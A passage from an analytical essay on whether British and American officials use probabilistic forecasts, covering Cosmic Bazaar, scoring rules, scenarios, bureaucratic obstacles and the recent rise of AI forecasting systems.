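Nassim Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, objects more broadly that forecasting tournaments reward people for being right about yes-or-no questions, when what matters is how much damage events do, and a few extreme events do most of it. Tetlock and Mellers concede much of this. They write that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect praise. They still think agencies should score their forecasts,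 because an agency that only reacts to its last public failure will just swap missed warnings for false alarms, while scoring could help it reduce both. This is a good argument for tournaments, but it doesn't make a good average score evidence that someone can judge the risk of a world war.

For the worst risks, Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest also checking whether analysts had considered an event before it happened, even if they had judged it unlikely. This standard is easier to meet than giving a correct probability, but a single unexpected event is enough to test it.

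Warnings are also hard to score, because a good one may stop the event. If an analyst gives an attack an 80% chance and the police then arrest the plotters, the forecast scores badly. Hetherington and Dear would record whether anyone acted on a prediction, and count that as a sign it was useful. This seems right, but a false alarm can also lead to arrests, so someone would have to check what the police found.

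### Events without much precedent

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence recognised the danger sooner than public forecasters did. IFP notes that US intelligence was calling the risk notable from early December 2021, and later very high. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters also had only public information, so they may have been slow for the same reason, though their forecasts remain private. One invasion cannot settle which method is better, and IFP also credits a Metaculus user with one of the earliest warnings about covid-19. But the case is a reason not to let forecasters who have only public information overrule analysts with access to secret intelligence.

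Forecasters had plenty of public information about AI and still underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90bn in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI systems had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026.

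Most of these failures follow from a single mistake about how fast AI was improving. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last. Most forecasters also rightly expected AI to have little effect on jobs and economic growth so far. But an official who relied on superforecasters' predictions about AI would have prepared too late, and AI was one of the subjects that Cosmic Bazaar and INFER chose for their joint questions.

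The British government also uses scenarios for such subjects. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and disruption is limited, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and poses severe risks. Each is a coherent story built from six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. The report calls the scenarios "not predictions" and treats their likelihood as out of scope. It argues that calculating probabilities will not remove the uncertainty when people do not know the range of possible outcomes, but that officials can still ask how a policy would fare in each future.

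This is useful for finding a policy that fails badly in one of the five scenarios, but less useful for deciding how much to spend on avoiding that failure, because a minister would want to know whether "Take-Off" has a 2% or a 30% chance. A scenario with no probability also can't be proved wrong, like a threat level with no deadline. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* summarises a review that found robust evidence for the value of human forecasting but little for foresight methods such as scenarios, largely because users of those methods had shown little interest in testing them.

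Scenarios can be checked against events if they contain dates and numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own American scenario, *AI 2027*, which has both. They calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this to about 75%. Their scenario had therefore overestimated the pace of progress, which the superforecasters had underestimated. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) also evaluates the scenarios the OBR published in July 2020. The Government Office for Science could attach a few resolvable questions to each of its five futures, so that officials could track which one events were starting to resemble.

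## Whether ministers and senior officials used the forecasts

The clearest public example of a Cosmic Bazaar forecast changing what British officials did is still the warning about Mozambique, which led others in government to look at the country more closely. But there is no public record of what they found or whether any minister heard about it.

*How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* adds that by April 2021 the tournament's insights were "trickling" into policy teams working on covid-19 and counter-terrorism, but it names no forecast or decision. When INFER announced its collaboration with Cosmic Bazaar in 2023, one of its researchers said both platforms had had a "positive impact" on policy but gave no example.

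In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen of Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, presented Cosmic Bazaar as a model for American agencies. They praised its "amazing results", by which they meant wide use. Officials had made 19,000 forecasts on it by November 2021, nearly double the April total. But the white paper gives no evidence that anyone acted on those forecasts. It also gives no accuracy scores, though it suggests that having such a broad group of forecasters probably improved accuracy.

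A former senior policy adviser at the Treasury, who now directs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, has since written that the UK "closed its internal forecasting market". The director probably meant Cosmic Bazaar, but did not name it or give a date or reason, and Cosmic Bazaar was a prediction poll, not a market. The government does not seem to have announced a closure. The tournament was running in February 2023, and the questions it shared with INFER closed in January 2024, but the tournament itself may not have ended then. It may have closed because nobody used the forecasts, but it could equally have lost its funding for an unrelated reason.

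### Questions that can be scored and questions ministers ask

Even very accurate forecasts are of little use to a minister if they are about the wrong things. Tournaments face a rigour–relevance trade-off. They need resolvable questions, with a deadline and a clear test of what happened, but The Economist says policymakers are often drawn to broader ones, such as "what does Russia want?" No event could settle that question, because an analyst who thinks Russia wants security and one who thinks it wants an empire could both explain almost anything Russia does.

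Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, suggested splitting a broad question, such as whether China will become more aggressive, into narrow ones linked by conditional probabilities. Forecasters can estimate the probability that China will seize an island in the South China Sea by a certain date if it is becoming more aggressive, and the probability if it isn't. Suppose their estimates are 20% and 5%, and a minister initially thinks there is a 30% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. The overall probability of a seizure is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5%. Of those 9.5 percentage points, 6 come from the case where China is becoming more aggressive. So if China seizes an island by that date, the minister's 30% should rise to 6/9.5, or about 63%. If it doesn't, the 30% should fall only to about 27%.

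This is better than arguing about what China is like, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Forecasters can be scored only on the 9.5%, not on the 20% and the 5% separately, because no event will show beyond dispute whether China was "becoming more aggressive". Forecasters who said 15% and about 7% would have reached the same 9.5% and received the same score, but a seizure would then raise the minister's belief to only 47%. The link between the narrow question and the broad one still depends on judgement, though that judgement is at least written down.

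Several narrow questions would give the minister more information, but an island seizure and a naval build-up could both follow from one decision in Beijing, and counting them as separate evidence would then exaggerate the change. Foretell, the Georgetown University platform that later became INFER, used clusters of such questions to study technological competition between the United States and China. In 2021 The Economist thought it too early to say whether the approach would succeed.

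The Swift Centre's director thinks the problem starts earlier, with the choice of questions. Senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, the director writes, while forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that nobody in government has asked. The director runs forecasting workshops for government teams, so has an interest in this diagnosis, but the Mozambique case fits it, because somebody had to think of asking about Mozambique before the forecasters could be right about it. Ciocca and colleagues recommend letting policymakers submit questions, which would most help officials who already know what they want to ask.

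### What reaches a minister

Advice to a British minister passes through senior officials and the minister's private office, the civil servants who manage the minister's papers. According to the director, if a submission contains a raw percentage, one of them will probably send it back as too technical. If the percentage reaches the minister, the minister may not know what to do with it. The director recalls working with ministers who could not read a graph properly. This is one person's account, but Hughes and colleagues note that the Covid-19 Inquiry heard similar evidence that Boris Johnson struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs during the pandemic.

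Ministers and officials can also drop the Yardstick's terms when they present an assessment to the public. In January 2021 NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, judged there was a "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50% on the Yardstick) that the Alpha variant of covid-19 was deadlier than earlier ones. Johnson told a press conference that there was some evidence the variant might be linked to higher mortality. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said that about 10 in 1,000 infected men in their sixties would normally die, and perhaps 13 or 14 with the new variant, but stressed that the figures were uncertain.

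So the public heard a number for how much deadlier the variant might be, but not for how likely it was to be deadlier. Johnson conveyed that there was doubt but left out the probability band, and his wording was compatible with a probability of 10% or 80%. When NERVTAG raised its judgement to "likely" in February, nobody could have detected the change by comparing the new judgement with Johnson's January statement. This shows that a carefully chosen phrase can be lost as soon as someone paraphrases it. It doesn't show that Johnson misunderstood the advice, and a press conference is a poor guide to what ministers discuss in private.

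Some direct evidence of how senior British officials treat uncertain intelligence comes from an exercise that Hughes and colleagues ran with 16 of them in January 2024. In an invented scenario about election security, the officials received assessments supposedly based on the output of an AI system for classifying data. They were willing to use these to start an investigation or decide what information to collect next, but not to take high-stakes action without support from sources they could interpret. They also examined the AI-derived material much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. One participant knew too little about AI to feel confident making a decision.

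The exercise tested AI-derived intelligence, not the Yardstick or a crowd forecast, and people may be more careful than usual when they know they are being watched. Still, the officials' response resembles the Mozambique case, where an unfamiliar kind of evidence led people to look more closely. If forecasts mainly prompt people to look more closely, their influence will be hard to trace, because the later assessment will cite what those people found.

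### Forecasts as a way to find disagreement

The director argues that a forecast can be useful even if the minister never sees it. On this view, most decision-makers don't care whether one forecaster is slightly more accurate than another, but it helps to find out that two people in the same meeting have forecasts 40 percentage points apart. If both had said only that something "could" happen, they might have gone on thinking they agreed. Once they see the gap, they can ask what each of them knows or assumes, which can improve the advice even if the final version contains no numbers.

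This seems right, so counting the forecasts cited in official papers will miss some of their value. It also partly supports the Yardstick. No band on the Yardstick is more than about 20 percentage points wide, so two people who are 40 points apart would have to choose different phrases. They would discover their disagreement just as well with the Yardstick as with numbers, provided that people used it in policy meetings as well as in intelligence assessments.

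But finding a disagreement doesn't show who is right. If one official says 30% and another says 70%, comparing their past accuracy is one of the few neutral ways to decide whom to believe. The director accepts that forecasts must not be "wildly wrong", and an organisation would find out whether they are by scoring them.

The Swift Centre has tried to fit forecasts into the way officials work by running a competition for AI policy advice based on forecasts. The advice was aimed at an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The competition drew 29 submissions, which shows that people can write advice in this form, but not that officials will use it.

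### Why American agencies ignored their own market

The best evidence on why governments neglect forecasts comes from the United States, whose intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market from 2010 to 2020. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz report one official's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market. None of the officials they interviewed knew of any attempt to include results from prediction polls, the kind of system Cosmic Bazaar used, in a finished report.

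No office wanted long-term responsibility for the market. IARPA had developed it, and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it over and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent system was outside their research mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor. They asked how new forecasting projects could become permanent, and sorted each answer by the obstacle or obstacles it implied.

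Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews. Analysts had little to gain from using the forecasts, and some may have feared having their mistakes recorded. One interviewee called crowdsourcing "disruptive" because it gave views equal weight regardless of rank. The Economist had praised Cosmic Bazaar for the same feature.

Another 56% cited a lack of interest among decision-makers. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. This is true unless the decision's break-even probability falls between the two.

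In 48% of the interviews, interviewees mentioned doubts about the forecasts' accuracy or not knowing how accurate they were. An analyst who had never used the platforms thought they were for "people who were bored" and "did not have an actual job". Only 8% of interviewees mentioned difficulty of use, and only 8% mentioned a lack of transparency.

These percentages are rough. With 25 interviewees, 60% is 15 people and 48% is 12, so the order of the top three obstacles means little. The three researchers counted an answer towards an obstacle if any one of them thought it was relevant. The interviewees all knew about the platforms, many through earlier forecasting projects, so they may have been keener on forecasting than most of their colleagues. But the gap between the three common obstacles and the two rare ones is too large for these problems to explain.

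Many of those who cited a lack of interest thought one senior supporter could solve the problem, because analysts would start to include the crowd's forecast if an under-secretary asked to see it in every report. For a while, Britain had a similar supporter in Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's adviser, who endorsed Tetlock's book in 2020 and hired a superforecaster to work in Downing Street. Cummings had left by the time The Economist described Cosmic Bazaar in April 2021, and it is unknown whether he ever used its forecasts.

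One interviewee thought that a few stories of forecasts influencing senior policymakers would increase adoption more than any rigorous study of accuracy. If so, the Mozambique story may have been better publicity for PHIA than a table of Brier scores would have been, though it is much weaker evidence.

The lack of interest is odd, because American officials also say they want numbers. Ciocca and colleagues asked 25 policy experts and former analysts how a report should express likelihood, and most preferred percentages. One suggested rounding to the nearest 5% to avoid exaggerating the precision, which would partly answer PHIA's objection to numbers. A difference in the kinds of people interviewed probably doesn't explain the contrast, because the two studies share an author and may have drawn on many of the same interviews.

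More likely, they asked about different things. Someone can prefer "60%" to "likely" in a report they are already reading without wanting more reports full of percentages. A number is also easier to ignore when it comes with no reasons. Rieber told The Economist that if you thought the chance of war was 30%, learning that it is 70% is not enough, because you need to understand what leads to the higher figure. Many interviewees wanted to know who had made a forecast and how. Putting numbers in British assessments might therefore help ministers understand the assessments, as the experiments on wording suggest, without making ministers more likely to act on them.

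### Whether AI forecasting removes the obstacles

AI systems can now produce good forecasts without a crowd. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an "AI superforecaster" is usually an ordinary model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, ten human professionals beat a team of the best AI forecasters by 20.03 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026. Wilson reports that it was 0.26 by the summer, far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

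Other tests have produced similar results. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

The time and money saved by using AI instead of human forecasters may matter more than any difference in accuracy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. An official could ask an AI system dozens of questions in an afternoon, without recruiting 2,000 colleagues to answer them. The system can also write out its reasoning, which might satisfy some people who wanted more than a percentage.

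Cheap AI forecasts would also make it easier to split a broad question into narrow ones, sometimes dozens of them. But this depends on conditional forecasts, which AI has been worse at. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and they were working on a better test.

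Ministers also need to know what effects their decisions will have, and even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead them about this. Suppose sanctions reduce the chance that a regime attacks its neighbour from 40% to 30% in a tense year, and from 4% to 3% in a calm one. If Britain imposes sanctions only in tense years, the correct forecast is a 30% chance of attack with sanctions and a 4% chance without them. A minister could easily conclude that sanctions make an attack much more likely, although they reduce the risk by a quarter.

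The solution is to compare tense years with other tense years, and to hold constant everything else that affects both the decision and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human crowd but not for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

Forecasters with good average scores can also do badly on particular subjects. AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 the top AI and human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it did in September.

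The bureaucratic obstacles are harder to remove. Once officials have heard of them, accurate AI forecasts address doubts about accuracy. But ease of use was not the main problem in the American interviews, and an AI system still needs an office to run it and a senior official who wants to see the answers. Alexander also thinks politicians remain hard to persuade. The Swift Centre's director reports that people building AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, keep finding that users want help choosing questions more than they want probabilities. AI systems can suggest questions too, but the 2026 tournaments tested only their answers.

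AI might be most useful for exposing disagreement. PHIA could get an AI forecast for each key judgement that has a deadline, and ask the analyst to explain any large difference between the two. This would cost little, and the minister would not need to see the AI forecast. When Samotin and colleagues proposed a similar rule for crowd forecasts, 60% of their interviewees supported it. The opponents feared that analysts would treat required forecasts as a formality.
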